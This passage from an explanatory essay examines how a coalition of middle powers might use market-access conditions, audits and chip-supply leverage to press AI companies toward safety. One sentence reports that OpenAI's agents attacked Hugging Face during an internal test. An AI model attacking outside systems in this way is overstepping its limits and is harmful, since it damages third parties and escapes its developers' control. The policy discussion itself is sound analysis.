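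Neither superpower would have to sign. If the European Union negotiated as one, as it does on trade, the coalition would need six parties, and each would gain something from the others' membership. This coalition would make better use of having few parties than a treaty that depends on the two most reluctant governments. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, would not wait for even six parties to agree. His *Statement* (2026) calls on every country to license AI companies and exclude from its market those that fail basic safety requirements.

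How much a coalition could demand depends on what compliance costs. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, a third of it in the six markets. If tests and audits cost $500 million, it will almost certainly pay to keep the $20 billion. If the coalition instead told it to stop training its next model, the company might expect to lose more than $20 billion to rivals elsewhere, and it would leave. Conditions on market access can therefore secure testing and openness more easily than restraint. They also apply most naturally to products on sale, but a model can do harm before it is sold, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. To cover internal testing, the coalition would have to make audits of internal work a condition of selling anything.

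A company that left would take its models with it, and hospitals, banks and ministries might by then depend on them. Brookings points out that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry. It advises middle powers to pursue modest collective aims, such as keeping a choice of suppliers and some bargaining power.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates should shift their focus from global governance to the national interests of middle powers. A government persuaded by this might invest in its own AI industry before risking its access to American models.

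Countries that supply chips or chipmaking machines have more to bargain with than those that only buy AI. Forethought discusses a deal in which they would keep supplying the United States in exchange for access to frontier models. The United States might break the deal once it no longer needed them, and Forethought considers an extreme remedy, switches with which allies could destroy American data centres. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could take the milder step of attaching safety conditions to what they sell. Unlike conditions on sales of the finished product, these would put pressure on developers before they trained a model. But they would also invite retaliation from the United States, which all three rely on for their defence.
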